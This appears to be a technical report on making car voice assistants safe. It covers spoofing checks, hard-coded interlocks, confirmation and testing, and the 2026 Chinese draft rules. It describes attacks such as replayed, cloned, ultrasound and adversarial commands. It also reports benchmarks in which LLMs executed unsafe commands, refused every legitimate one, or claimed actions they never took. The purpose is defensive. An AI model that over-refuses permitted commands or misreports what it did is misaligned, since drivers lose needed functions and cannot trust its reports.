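Telling whether a voice comes from inside the car is a separate problem. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Physical Awareness to LLMs through Sounds*, tested this in an ES6, an electric SUV from the Chinese carmaker NIO, where most of the team works. They fitted the car with four microphones and trained two language models, using only simulated sound, to judge whether a sound had a direct path to the microphones. The models told inside from outside correctly in 84.5% and 87% of cases, and left from right in about 90% and 92.5%. Training on recordings from the car would probably improve these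 results, but at the tested rates even the better model would get inside or outside wrong for about one sound in eight, which is too often for deciding whether to unlock a door.

A cabin camera could add evidence that sound alone cannot fake. The software would compare how far the driver's mouth opens in each video frame with the rise and fall of the recorded speech. If the driver's lips are still while the microphone picks up "headlights off", the driver did not say it. The same test would reject a radio presenter, a cloned voice, and commands sent by ultrasound or laser, since none of them moves the driver's mouth.

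Lip matching would fail when a hand or mask covers the driver's mouth, or when the driver looks over a shoulder. If the driver sings along with the radio, the system could attribute the radio's words to him. A camera aimed at the driver also cannot confirm a command from the back seat. Before relying on lip matching, a manufacturer would need to measure how often it rejects ordinary drivers' commands, both by day and at night.

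The table shows how the checks apply to four voices that might give an unwanted command. None of them uses ultrasound or light, so all four pass the checks at the microphone.

| Check | Voice on the car radio | Passenger | Phone caller | Person outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playback subtraction | Mostly fails | Passes | Mostly fails on the car's hands-free system, passes on a phone's own loudspeaker | Passes |
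| Fingerprints | Fails only if the recording is known | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Liveness detection | Should fail | Passes | Should fail | Passes, unless using a loudspeaker |
| Speaker verification | Fails, unless it is a recording or clone of an enrolled person | Fails, unless enrolled | Fails, unless enrolled | Fails, unless enrolled |
| Location | Uncertain, since several loudspeakers play it | Passes as a passenger | Depends on where the loudspeaker is | Should fail |
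| Matching the driver's lips | Fails, unless the driver's lips happen to match | Fails | Fails, unless the driver's lips happen to match | Fails |

A passenger is a live person inside the car, so only speaker verification or a check that the driver is the one speaking can block a passenger's commands. If the passenger is the driver's wife and has enrolled her own voice, speaker verification accepts her too. Whether she can operate the headlights then depends on a rule about which functions each seat can control. Speaker verification also accepts her voice when she calls from home. If the call plays from a phone on the passenger seat, liveness detection and lip matching are the main checks left.

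### When attacks are rare

Suppose a carmaker adds a check that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly refuses 3% of genuine commands. In the fleet of 20 million cars from the earlier estimate, drivers give 80 million commands a day. Assume that attackers send 80 a day, one for every million genuine commands. Each day, the check would block 76 attacks and let 4 through, but it would also refuse 2.4 million genuine commands.

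The table compares this with two other cases. In one, the carmaker applies the check only to hazardous commands, which make up one genuine command in 100, and every attack uses a hazardous command. In the other, attacks make up a much higher share of all attempts, 5%. *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) reports that the competition's scoring assumes this share.

| Per day | Attacks | Blocked | Let through | Genuine commands refused | Refused for each attack blocked |
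|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on every command | 80 | 76 | 4 | 2,400,000 | about 31,600 |
| Check on hazardous commands only | 80 | 76 | 4 | 24,000 | about 316 |
| 5% of 80 million attempts are attacks | 4,000,000 | 3,800,000 | 200,000 | 2,280,000 | 0.6 |

Most refusals are correct at the attack rate the competition assumes, but when attacks are rare, nearly every refusal blocks a legitimate driver, even though the check is just as accurate. A driver who gives four commands a day would be wrongly refused about every eight days if the check covered every command, and about every two years if it covered only hazardous ones. Drivers would probably accept the lower rate, but switch off a check with the higher one if the car allowed it.

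Adding more checks of the same quality increases refusals of genuine commands. If three checks each independently refuse 3% of these commands, together they refuse 8.7%. The assumed check is also more accurate than those tested in a moving vehicle. The best of those methods had a 24.2% error rate in a vehicle it had not been trained on. At that rate, the check would refuse the same driver about once a day and let through nearly a quarter of the attacks.

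The 95% figure also applies to a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating one recording gives lower odds, because the check will tend to reject the same sound each time, but a long video on a passenger's phone could contain many different versions.

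## Deciding whether a command may be carried out

Checking the speaker's voice would not have stopped the Lynk & Co car from turning off its headlights, because the driver was the one speaking. A car therefore also needs command validation, which decides whether an action is acceptable at that moment, whoever asked for it.

### Five steps

Some carmakers have put what Gasgoo calls a "safety gate" between the voice system and the headlights. The gate checks the car's speed, whether it is moving and whether it is day or night. If the combination looks dangerous, it rejects the command or demands a second confirmation. A fuller procedure, usable for any function, would have five steps:

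1. Classify the action by the harm it could do.
2. Read the state of the vehicle, such as gear, speed, darkness and rain.
3. Check whether this speaker may operate this function.
4. If the words fit several actions, choose the one with the narrowest scope.
5. Execute the action, ask a question or refuse.

Classifying the action means looking at everything the command would change, including side effects. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes an experimental in-car assistant that predicts the car's state after a proposed action and applies its rules to that state. One example rule closes every window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. If the driver's window is 25% open and the front passenger's is fully open, a request for cool air closes both. A validator that treated the request only as climate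 control would not check whether someone had an arm out of the window.

If the vehicle's state is unknown, for instance because a sensor has failed, the cautious assumption for the headlights is that the car is moving in the dark.

The speaker's role is often uncertain too, since microphones can place a voice in the wrong seat. A carmaker could give anyone the car can't identify the same rights as a passenger, which need not mean refusing every command. In the benchmark by Afroze and colleagues, for example, the correct response to a passenger who says "Unlock all doors" in a parked car is to ask for confirmation.

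When a command is vague, the system should choose the interpretation that removes the least protection. "Turn off the lights" might mean one reading light, all the cabin lights or every lamp on the car, and the reading light is the safest guess because a narrow scope limits the damage if the guess is wrong. On a dark road, "turn on the lights" should include the headlights, because an unwanted reading light does far less harm than missing headlights.

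Questions to the driver come last because a driver shouldn't have to confirm an action that the car will refuse anyway. A refusal should also give its reason. Afroze and colleagues separate commands that are unsafe or unauthorised from commands for which the car has no function, and the driver needs to know which kind was refused. If the car replies "Only when parked", the driver knows to stop first, which isn't clear from "I can't do that yet".

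### How engineers grade the harm

Car engineers already have a method for the first step. ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, rates each hazardous event on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains:

- Severity (S0 to S3) is the harm the event could do, from no injuries to fatal ones.
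- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in the situation where the event would be dangerous, from almost never to very frequently.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for an average driver to avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest.

The sum of the three numbers determines the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, which has the strictest requirements. Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give ASIL C, B and A, respectively. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL.

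*Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) applies this to a headlamp system. It rates one hazard S3, E3 and C3, which adds up to 9 and gives ASIL C, and another S1, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL A. Losing the headlights at 100 km/h on an unlit road would plausibly also be rated S3, E3 and C3. If the driver could find the light switch by touch, controllability might improve to C2, which would lower the level to ASIL B. Moving the switch into a menu can therefore raise the safety requirements for the rest of the lighting system.

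Exposure describes how often people drive on dark roads. It doesn't include the assistant's error rate, so a carmaker can't lower the ASIL by arguing that the assistant rarely misunderstands anyone.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but the Z20's lamps, wiring and computer may all have worked as built. Harm of this kind falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate for a situation and misuse that engineers could have foreseen. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses that such harm can come even from a component that needs no ASIL. A voice assistant first built for choosing music could easily be such a component.

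ISO 21448 distinguishes two causes, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024). A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, for example when a recogniser misses the word "reading". A specification insufficiency is a gap in the engineers' description of what the system should do. The company added the missing rule to the Z20 the next day, which shows that the specification was incomplete, whether or not the recogniser also failed.

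### "Turn off all the lights"

Suppose a car applies the five steps to this sentence under these rules: anyone may switch the cabin lights at their own seat, and the driver may switch all the cabin lights. Only the driver may turn off the exterior lights by voice, and only in Park.

| Situation | Harm if the exterior lights went off | Driver says it | Passenger says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | Usually none | Cabin lights go off; the car asks whether to turn off the exterior lights too | The passenger's reading light goes off |
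| 100 km/h by day | Little at first, more in a tunnel or at dusk | Cabin lights go off; exterior lights stay as they are | The passenger's reading light goes off |
| 100 km/h at night | Possibly fatal | Cabin lights go off; exterior lights stay on | The passenger's reading light goes off |

The car applies the same headlight rule by day and at night, although the danger differs greatly. A rule that allowed headlights off in daylight would need a reliable light sensor and would have to reverse the change when daylight ended. According to *Lights*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, a driver can override the automatic headlights by hand, and the choice lasts for the current drive. On a long afternoon journey, it could still apply after sunset. Hardly anyone needs to turn the headlights off by voice while driving, so the simpler rule inconveniences almost no one.

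A command can also do harm when the car is in Park. A car that has broken down on the hard shoulder of a motorway is in Park, and approaching drivers see it by its lights. The car in the example therefore asks the driver about the exterior lights even in Park. If the hazard warning lights were on, it could refuse the command.

The same rules would have helped in the February crash. With them in place, software that reduced "turn off all reading lights" to "turn off all lights" would have darkened the cabin, which is roughly what the driver wanted, and left the headlights on.

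### Why the interlock belongs outside the model

A carmaker could write these rules into the instructions of the language model that interprets the commands. Afroze and colleagues tested this approach with 202 written scenarios. Each model received a detailed policy, the command, the speaker's role and the state of the car, and chose one of the seven possible decisions. Immediate execution was correct in 41 scenarios and wrong in the other 161.

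| Model | Correct decisions | Wrongly executed, of 161 | Wrongly refused, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 | 0 |

Even the best models executed about one command in 80 that they should have held back. This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary driving, where most requests can simply be carried out, and the errors vary in severity. But the models had the policy and an accurate transcript, and a real assistant often lacks an accurate transcript. The two Llama models did much worse, and they are closer to what a car could use without a connection because they are small enough to run on a modest graphics card.

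When Afroze and colleagues replaced the detailed policy with general advice about vehicle safety, Llama 3.2 3B avoided wrongly executing any commands, but only by refusing all 41 legitimate ones as well. They conclude that a car needs an independent layer to enforce the rules.

An interlock is such a layer. For the headlights it can be very short:

$$\text{allow}=(\text{new setting is "on"})\ \lor\ (\text{request came from the manual switch})\ \lor\ (\text{gear is Park})$$

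The sign ∨ means "or", so the rule allows the change if at least one condition holds. It does not use words, intents or confidence scores, so no phrasing can get around it. Engineers can test every case, since the three conditions have only eight combinations.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the general argument for this design. The language model only proposes an action from a fixed list, and a separate program without a language model allows or denies it. If that program is correct and every action must pass through it, nothing the model outputs can cause a denied action to be carried out.

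Both conditions matter, as the Zeekr 007 shows. Its refusal to turn off the headlights was apparently also a fixed rule, but it covered only one intent, and the command "all lights off" reached the same lamps by another path. The best place for an interlock is therefore just before the actuator, where all paths meet.

Android's automotive software already offers some barriers at this level. A carmaker can stop Android apps from changing a setting, so that only lower-level software can change it, according to Android Open Source Project's *Vendor properties*. Android Open Source Project's *Vehicle system isolation* describes filters that limit which messages can reach the vehicle's internal network. It also recommends letting only system apps control the windows and climate. But an assistant that isn't allowed to change the headlight setting can't turn the headlights on either. A rule that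 treats "on" and "off" differently, or depends on the gear, needs its own program, for instance in the unit that controls the lamps. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the Z20's central electronic architecture had at first not isolated the permissions for safety-critical functions well enough.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when a check crashes. The assistant built by Bouchekir and colleagues skips the check, so that a faulty check never blocks a correct action. This is sensible for a benchmark that rewards completed tasks. At night, however, a check that crashes should block a command to switch off the headlights, because leaving them on is safer.

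Their assistant also shows the limits of adding checks around a language model. In 30 test tasks with a simulated driver, it succeeded in all three attempts at 53.3% of tasks, compared with 50.0% for the organisers' baseline. Its time per turn rose from 3.2 to 19.2 seconds, long enough for a car at 110 km/h to travel nearly 600 metres. Much of the delay presumably comes from sending drafts back to the model for revision, which a simple interlock doesn't do. The language model also translates the written policy into rules, and any rule that the software can't validate becomes only advice. For a handful of dangerous functions, engineers would do better to write the rules by hand.

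#### What an interlock could achieve

The earlier estimate for 20 million cars gave 20 hazardous actions a day from false activations if no interlock stopped them. If an interlock fails once in 1,000 times, the number becomes

$$20\times\frac{1}{1000}=0.02\text{ a day}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.02\times365\approx7\text{ a year}$$

The same interlock would cut the 112 hazardous actions a day from misunderstood requests to about 41 a year.

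The calculation assumes that failures are random, as when a sensor occasionally gives a wrong reading. But a gap in the rules causes the same failure every time. If one hazardous command in 100 takes a path that the interlock doesn't cover, at least 0.2 hazardous actions a day get through, or 73 a year, however reliable the interlock is elsewhere. Looking for uncovered paths may therefore be more useful than making a covered one more reliable.

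### Ways of asking

For many commands, refusing is too strict and executing at once is too risky, so the car has to ask. It can do this in four main ways:

| Method | Protection against a false activation | Protection against a wrong intent | Cost to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit confirmation: the car names the action as it carries it out | None beforehand | The driver may notice and reverse it | A short announcement |
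| Spoken confirmation: the car asks and waits for "yes" | Weak, because other speech can supply the "yes" | Good, if the question names the action and the driver listens | Several seconds of attention |
| Spoken PIN | Strong | As for spoken confirmation | The longest exchange, and others can overhear the number |
| Button press | Strong, because sound cannot press a button | Good, if the car names the action first | One movement of a finger |

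Implicit confirmation suits actions that are harmless and easy to undo. If the assistant says "Turning off the front left reading light", the user notices a mistake at once and can easily correct it. Implicit confirmation is unsuitable for turning off the headlights, because the driver would learn of a mistake too late.

Spoken confirmation relies on the same audio channel that may have just failed. Rain that garbled the command will also garble the answer, and the assistant can pick up a "yes" from ongoing conversation, as in the Portland case. A longer answer such as "confirm headlights off" is less likely to be said by accident, and silence should always count as a no. Neither measure helps against an attacker who knows the expected answer.

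Asking also takes time. At 110 km/h a car travels about 92 metres during a three-second exchange. The driver can watch the road meanwhile, but Google's *Interaction principles*, a guide for designers of in-car software, warns that even hands-free voice interaction takes mental effort and can reduce attention to the road. In 2015 researchers at the University of Utah, working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, found that the distraction could linger for up to 27 seconds after a driver finished a voice task. That was the worst result among the systems of the time, and newer assistants may demand less. But a car that asks about every command would add to the distraction that voice control is supposed to reduce, and drivers would get used to saying "yes" without listening.

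Voice assistants commonly require a PIN to unlock doors at home. Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires one before a voice command can unlock a lock, disarm an alarm, or operate a door, garage, gate or window. It advises against using a simple yes or no to confirm commands to security devices. Amazon leaves unlocking by voice off by default. When it introduced the feature, Consumer Reports explained that users had to speak their PIN each time they asked Alexa to unlock a door.

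Ordinary conversation is very unlikely to contain the right four digits just after a false activation, so a PIN works well against accidents. It gives less protection against people nearby. Amazon's *Connected Vehicle Skills for Alexa* gives the example "Alexa, start my car with PIN 1234", and anyone who records that sentence has both the command and the code. A child who often rides in the car would soon learn the PIN too. A PIN also doesn't help if the assistant has misunderstood the command and the driver doesn't realise which action the PIN will authorise. These weaknesses, and the time it takes to give a PIN, make it better suited to starting a parked car than to commands given while driving.

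A button on the steering wheel is the best way to confirm risky commands in a moving car, because noise cannot trigger the button or interfere with a press. Under Google's guide, drivers may start, end or interrupt a spoken dialogue by hand. The car would say "Unlock all doors? Press to confirm", and the driver would press the button or ignore the prompt. A press shows that someone at the wheel agreed, but they may not have understood the question.

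Whatever the method of confirmation, designers must still decide when the assistant should ask. Bouchekir and colleagues found that their code could check whether the assistant had asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. Ambiguous requests were their weakest category, with 40% of tasks solved in all three attempts. A fixed list of risky actions avoids this problem for the actions on the list.

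Another useful idea from the home rules is to treat the two directions of an action differently. Google accepts a simple "yes" for locking a door but requires a PIN for unlocking it. In Amazon's *Activate Your Home Security System with an Alexa Routine*, an automatic routine can arm an alarm but cannot disarm it. Locking a door or arming an alarm by mistake leaves the house secure. Carmakers can copy this approach for headlights, but not always for doors, because a locked door can trap someone.

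### Safe fallback

When a command is doubtful, refused or unsuccessful, the car still has to be in some state. Choosing that state in advance, function by function, is the purpose of a safe fallback. The following is one possible set of rules:

| Function | State when a command is doubtful or fails | Command to accept from anyone | Manual control to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights and tail lights | Stay on | "Lights on" | A switch or stalk that works without the screen |
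| Wipers in rain | Keep running | "Wipers on" or "faster" | A stalk or wheel button |
| Defroster | Keeps running | "Defroster on" | A button |
| Windows and sunroof | Stop where they are | "Stop" | A switch beside each window |
| Doors | Stay locked while moving, unlock after a crash | None that is safe in every state | A mechanical handle inside |

The system should be most lenient with the command that turns the headlights back on. The Z20 did the opposite, obeying "off" at once and failing to act on "on". If someone shouts "lights!" on a dark road, the car can turn the headlights on without a wake word, speaker verification or confirmation, and at a very low confidence threshold. At worst, a mistake would turn on lights that nobody needed. The recogniser for these few phrases has to run in the car, since a dark road may also have no mobile coverage. Ideally, a car with a light sensor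 would turn the headlights back on by itself when moving in the dark, so the driver would not have to say anything.

Voice can't be the only way to undo a command, because the conditions that made it fail may still be present. In some Teslas, pulling the turn signal stalk brings up the exterior light controls on the screen. This is quicker than searching through menus, but the driver still has to look at the screen and touch the right spot. If the screen has frozen, these controls are useless, but a switch wired to the lamp controller would still work.

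The car should also announce what it has changed and, where a mix-up would matter, what it has left alone. "Reading lights off, headlights still on" takes about two seconds to say. The announcement must be based on the measured state of the lamps, because the assistant may report a change that never happened. Bouchekir and colleagues include a check for this. If the assistant's reply claims that it closed all the windows but it never issued the command, the check sends the reply back for correction. The check compares the reply only with the commands, so detecting a jammed window would require a position sensor.

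#### Windows and doors

A fallback that looks cautious can be dangerous in some situations. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines remotely driven cars that brake when the connection fails. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. The paper argues that a fallback unable to handle foreseeable situations can itself count as an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448.

No window position is always safe. A closing window can injure a hand or a neck. An open one lets in rain, or a thief if the car is parked, but it may be the only way out after a car goes into water. It therefore makes more sense to control how the window moves than to require a particular position. A car could open a window fully on request but close it by voice only if the window has a sensor that makes it reverse when something is in the way. Without such a sensor, someone should have to hold a switch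 while the glass moves, because that person can see the window and let go. People in every seat should be able to stop the window by saying "stop".

Whether it is safe to carry out a door-lock command depends even more on the situation. An unlocked rear door at 100 km/h is dangerous for a child who can reach the handle, while a locked door can keep rescuers out after a crash. The validator has to detect which situation the car is in, but a crash may damage the sensors it uses to do so. Occupants and designers therefore rely on a mechanical handle as a last resort.

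Google's rule for homes requires a PIN to operate a window. The main concern with home windows is keeping out burglars, but people in cars open and close windows all the time for comfort. Requiring a PIN in a car would be unreasonable when someone just wants some air, and dangerous if the car were sinking. A carmaker can also set stricter rules for riskier actions, but it has to assess the risks for cars separately.

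### Whether to exclude voice from safety functions

Some critics think the assistant should have no access to headlights, so carmakers should not need any of this for them. In CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots*, Jennifer Sensiba invokes the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. In her view, an assistant's mistake should at worst result in the wrong song or directions to the wrong café. She suggests that regulators may need to define "no-go zones" for artificial intelligence in cars. Ismail likewise wants carmakers to block the assistant's access to anything critical to safe driving.

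Pilots of the Eurofighter Typhoon, a European combat aircraft, can operate displays, radios and many other cockpit functions by voice, but they cannot release weapons or lower the landing gear that way. Speech is easier to recognise there than in a family car, because pilots train the system on their own voice and speak into a microphone in the oxygen mask. If engineers still exclude critical functions under those conditions, a carmaker that includes them needs a good reason. But the comparison depends on the pilot having a physical control for everything that voice can't do. In a car whose light settings are on a touchscreen, a driver who can't change them by voice has to use the screen.

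The main argument for voice control is that it lets drivers keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Under Google's design guide, anything on the screen should be readable within two seconds, in which time a car at 110 km/h travels 61 metres. A driver who has to find the wiper setting in a menu during a cloudburst may need several such glances, but can say "wipers faster" without looking away from the road. Banning voice commands could cause more crashes than it prevented if drivers used the touchscreen instead, although no study seems to have compared voice and touchscreen control of lights or wipers. The benefit of voice control is smaller if the car has a stalk that the driver can use without looking.

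Drivers with arthritis, a missing hand or weak fingers may find a stalk hard or painful to use, and those who steer with adapted controls may have no free hand. Voice control can give these drivers access to functions that others operate by hand. Some of them would also be unable to use the steering-wheel button recommended above for confirmation, so carmakers should allow another switch in its place, such as one operated by the head or a foot.

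Most of the disagreement disappears once the rules distinguish between opposite commands, such as turning the headlights on and turning them off. Drivers with limited hand use need to turn the headlights on and speed up the wipers, and an assistant that does either by mistake causes little harm. Almost nobody needs to turn the headlights off by voice at 100 km/h. A carmaker can block that one action with a rule enforced at the lamp and keep the other voice controls, which is roughly what Lynk & Co did after the crash.

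The wipers are a harder case because drivers have an ordinary reason to turn them off while moving, which is that the rain has stopped. A car with a rain sensor could accept "wipers off" when the windscreen is dry and refuse it in a downpour, but spray from a passing lorry can cover a dry windscreen within a second. The car would then have to restart the wipers without waiting for a command.

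## Testing and legal requirements for voice control in vehicles

Carmakers need to test voice control in the finished car in two ways. They have to play the assistant many hours of sound to measure how often it wakes or acts by accident. They also have to try each situation covered by an interlock, such as a rule that keeps the headlights on, to check that it blocks what it should. Few vehicle regulations mention voice commands, but two Chinese drafts from October 2026 do.

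### Measuring rare accidents

Engineers could park a production car and play television, radio, podcasts and advertisements in the cabin, in the languages of every market where the car is sold. The sound should come partly from the car's own loudspeakers and partly from a phone on a seat. Loudspeakers at head height can play recorded conversations over road noise. The engineers should log every activation and every change to a vehicle setting, reading the changes from the car's internal network because the assistant's reply may be wrong.

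Suppose they play T hours of sound and the assistant never wakes. The true rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. If false activations occur at random moments, r times an hour on average, the probability of none in T hours is e<sup>−rT</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$e^{-rT}=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

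A clean test of 300 hours therefore supports a claim of less than one false activation per 100 hours. Lower rates quickly become impractical to demonstrate:

| Rate to be ruled out | Hours needed without an event | Time for one car, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 hours | 30 | 30 hours |
| One in 100 hours | 300 | 12.5 days |
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| One in a million hours | 3,000,000 | 342 years |

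The last row uses the rate assumed in the earlier estimate for 20 million cars, which was one hazardous action per million hours of driving. Even with 1,000 test cars, a carmaker would need 125 days to show that its assistant has a lower rate.

A test that allows no false activations also fails many good assistants. An assistant that activates falsely once in 1,000 hours on average has a 26% chance of failing a 300-hour test. A longer test can allow a few false activations. With two in T hours, the upper bound on the rate is about 6.3/T, so 630 hours with at most two false activations support the same claim as 300 hours with none. The same assistant would fail the longer test only about 3% of the time.

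The formula assumes that the test audio resembles what people play in their cars and that no hour is repeated. Playing 30 hours of television ten times does not count as 300 hours, because a passage that sounds unlike the wake word will probably never wake the assistant, however often it plays. A software update that changes the detector also makes the old result unreliable, so the count of hours has to start again.

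Cars in use accumulate driving hours much faster. If 20 million cars are each driven for an hour a day, together they pass three million hours in less than four hours. A carmaker could, for instance, count how often someone undoes a voice command within ten seconds, without storing any audio. This would miss errors that nobody noticed and find dangerous ones only after customers had experienced them.

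### Replayed and crafted sounds

Engineers should count successful attacks per attempt instead of per hour. They can record an enrolled driver giving each hazardous command and play the recording through the car's loudspeakers, from a phone on the passenger seat and from outside an open window. They can then repeat the test with a cloned voice, and send the commands by ultrasound from a transmitter close to each microphone.

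Testing with adversarial sounds takes more work. Songs that fooled an older assistant are a poor test, because most such sounds stopped working within a few years. A carmaker with access to the model's internal parameters has an advantage over outside researchers, because it can run a white-box attack on its own recogniser and compute new sounds for each software version.

If n attempted attacks all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n, so 300 failures support a chance under 1%. But this holds only for sounds like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones. Engineers should therefore also test what happens if an attack succeeds, for example by feeding the intent "headlights off" directly into the car's software and checking that the lamps stay on.

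The commands that restore safety need testing too. People could say "lights on" fast and loudly, as a frightened driver might, while loudspeakers play the noise of heavy rain. It would take at least 300 successes in a row to support a failure rate under 1%.

### Testing an interlock case by case

Playing sound for hours is a bad way to find a gap in an interlock. The Zeekr 007 refused "turn off the headlights" but obeyed "turn off all vehicle lights". A test that played television audio might never have produced the second command, while an engineer with a list of phrasings would have found the fault in minutes.

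Suppose a car has 60 functions that people can control by voice. Engineers test each in four states (parked, stationary in Drive, moving by day and moving at night), from three seats (driver, front passenger and rear), with 20 phrasings:

$$60\times4\times3\times20=14{,}400$$

At ten seconds per case, an automatic test takes 40 hours, so a carmaker can repeat it after every software update. Rollers under the wheels can stand in for a road. Engineers have to write down the correct result for each case beforehand, and they should judge it by what the lamp or window does. These are examples:

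| Command | Speaker and state | Correct result | Fault that the case could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the headlights" | Driver, moving at night | Headlights stay on | No interlock |
| "Turn off all the lights" | Driver, stationary in Drive | Exterior lights stay on | A check attached to only one intent |
| "Switch to parking lights" | Driver, moving at night | Headlights stay on | Turning on one lamp turns off another |
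| "Lights!" | Driver, moving at night in heavy rain | Headlights come on | A recovery command that works only in quiet |
| "Close everything" | Rear passenger, parked | Windows without an anti-pinch sensor stay open | A broad phrase that reaches an unchecked function |

Twenty phrasings can't represent everything a language model accepts, so engineers can also test the interlock on its own, without speech. Testing 60 functions in four states, with two command sources (voice and manual switch), takes 480 cases. The spoken tests are then mainly for finding ways to bypass the interlock.

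Some faults appear only under conditions that this matrix leaves out, such as when the car loses its network connection or gear sensor, or when the check itself crashes. Testing these three failures as well as normal operation would raise the total to 57,600 cases, or 160 hours. Testing commands one at a time also misses faults that depend on the order of events, such as when someone turns the headlights off while parked and then drives away.

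### China's notice of 10 October 2026

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and three other authorities published a draft notice on new car designs on 10 October 2026. *China drafts new rules for cars* (2026), on the Malaysian motoring site paultan, describes its clause on voice and gesture control. While the car is moving, only the driver would be allowed to directly operate the demister or defroster, headlights, wipers, doors or bonnet by voice. Carmakers would also have to assess how reliable, convenient and safe such controls are.

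To comply with the clause, the car has to identify who is speaking, but its microphones can wrongly locate a passenger's voice in the driver's seat. The ban also covers media audio if "anyone other than the driver" includes a voice on the radio. It is less clear whether "directly" would allow a passenger to make a request that the driver then confirms with a button.

The clause also covers harmless commands. It would stop a front passenger from turning on the headlights or defroster by voice, although either could help a driver who can't see the road. The list doesn't include windows or sunroofs, so a child in the back seat could still close a window on someone's arm by voice.

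A second clause lets a car put lights, wipers and demisters on a touchscreen only if it also has physical controls for them, according to the financial news site JRJ (2026). This clause is as relevant to the Lynk & Co crash as the one on voice, because the Z20's drivers had to use a menu to change the headlight setting.

According to the state news agency Xinhua (2026), the notice would also require carmakers to analyse, during development, how a new design could fail in complex and extreme situations. They would have to leave the design out of the car if it failed the assessment. Xu (2026), in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, adds that carmakers' evidence must include tests on real cars, with traceable data. Until now, Xu explains, carmakers applying for approval have submitted reports showing that a car meets the existing standards. That system does not require them to test a command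 such as "turn off all the lights" unless a standard covers it.

New models would also need at least 30,000 km of reliability testing, or 500 hours at an average of 60 km/h. If engineers counted false activations during those hours and found none, they could claim a rate below one in 167 hours, which is little evidence about rare hazardous actions. The accounts of the notice mention neither such a count nor a matrix of spoken commands, so two carmakers could submit very different evidence for the same function.

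According to the technology news site IT之家 (2026), the carmaker would have to investigate after a crash or malfunction of a new design, record the key data and help the police with any accident investigation. These records could help investigators distinguish a misheard command from an attack, but only if they include the audio, or at least the transcript and the intent.

The voice clause has no legal force yet, and its wording may change, as the ministry is accepting comments until 10 November 2026. At a press conference on 20 October, the ministry said it would study the comments and speed up work on the final notice, IT之家 reports. From 1 January 2027, carmakers would have to submit the extra technical details when they apply for approval of a new model. The deadline for already approved models would be 1 July 2027. *China drafts new rules for cars* reports that carmakers would have to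 stop producing and recall any model that has safety hazards and lacks this evidence after that date.

### The lighting draft of 20 October 2026

Ten days after the notice, the ministry published a draft revision of GB 4785, the mandatory national standard on installing exterior lights. According to IT之家, which draws on the ministry's drafting notes, the draft bans switching off the listed lamps by voice. It allows voice commands to switch them on if the car indicates where the manual switch is. It bans gesture control of the lamps entirely.

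*首次明确:L3级以下车辆禁止安装"小蓝灯"禁用语音手势控制车灯* (2026), from the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, lists headlights, fog lights, turn signals, brake lights and reversing lights among the lamps covered by a ban on voice and gesture control. The ban applies to exterior lamps, so people could still turn off reading lights by voice.

This rule is much easier to test than the one in the notice, because engineers only have to check that no spoken sentence turns off a listed lamp. The car doesn't have to identify the speaker, measure its speed or detect whether it is dark. The draft still lets drivers turn the lamps on by voice, which is the command they need most on a dark road.

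The ban has no exception for parked cars in any of these accounts, so it is stricter than the rules that Lynk & Co and Zeekr introduced after the crash. The inconvenience to drivers is small, since someone in a parked car has time to find a switch.

High beams are a harder case because turning them off when another car approaches protects the other driver. Read literally, the draft would forbid a driver from doing this by saying "low beams". The final standard could solve this by allowing a voice command to change from high to low beams.

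The drafting notes propose that the standard take effect on 1 January 2028. 杭州网 expects it in 2027, but the drafting notes are the better source. IT之家 mentions a transition of up to 48 months for models that already have approval. According to a report by the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, carried by Wenzhou News (2026), the longest transition applies to certain technical clauses, such as those on devices that adjust the headlights. It is unclear whether the voice ban would get any transition. If it got the full 48 months, existing models could keep the function until the start of 2032.

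Comments are open until 19 December 2026. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) reports that the requirements are not yet in force and are not a general ban on switching lights on by voice.

### GB 4094 and the return of switches

In a third Chinese draft, the ministry proposes extending GB 4094, the mandatory standard for the symbols on a car's controls and warning lights, to the controls themselves. According to Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026), 19 functions would need their own physical control, including turn signals, hazard lights and wipers. tv3.lt's *Kinija nusprendė grąžinti mygtukus į automobilius*, a Lithuanian report, adds headlights, demisters, electric windows and gear selection.

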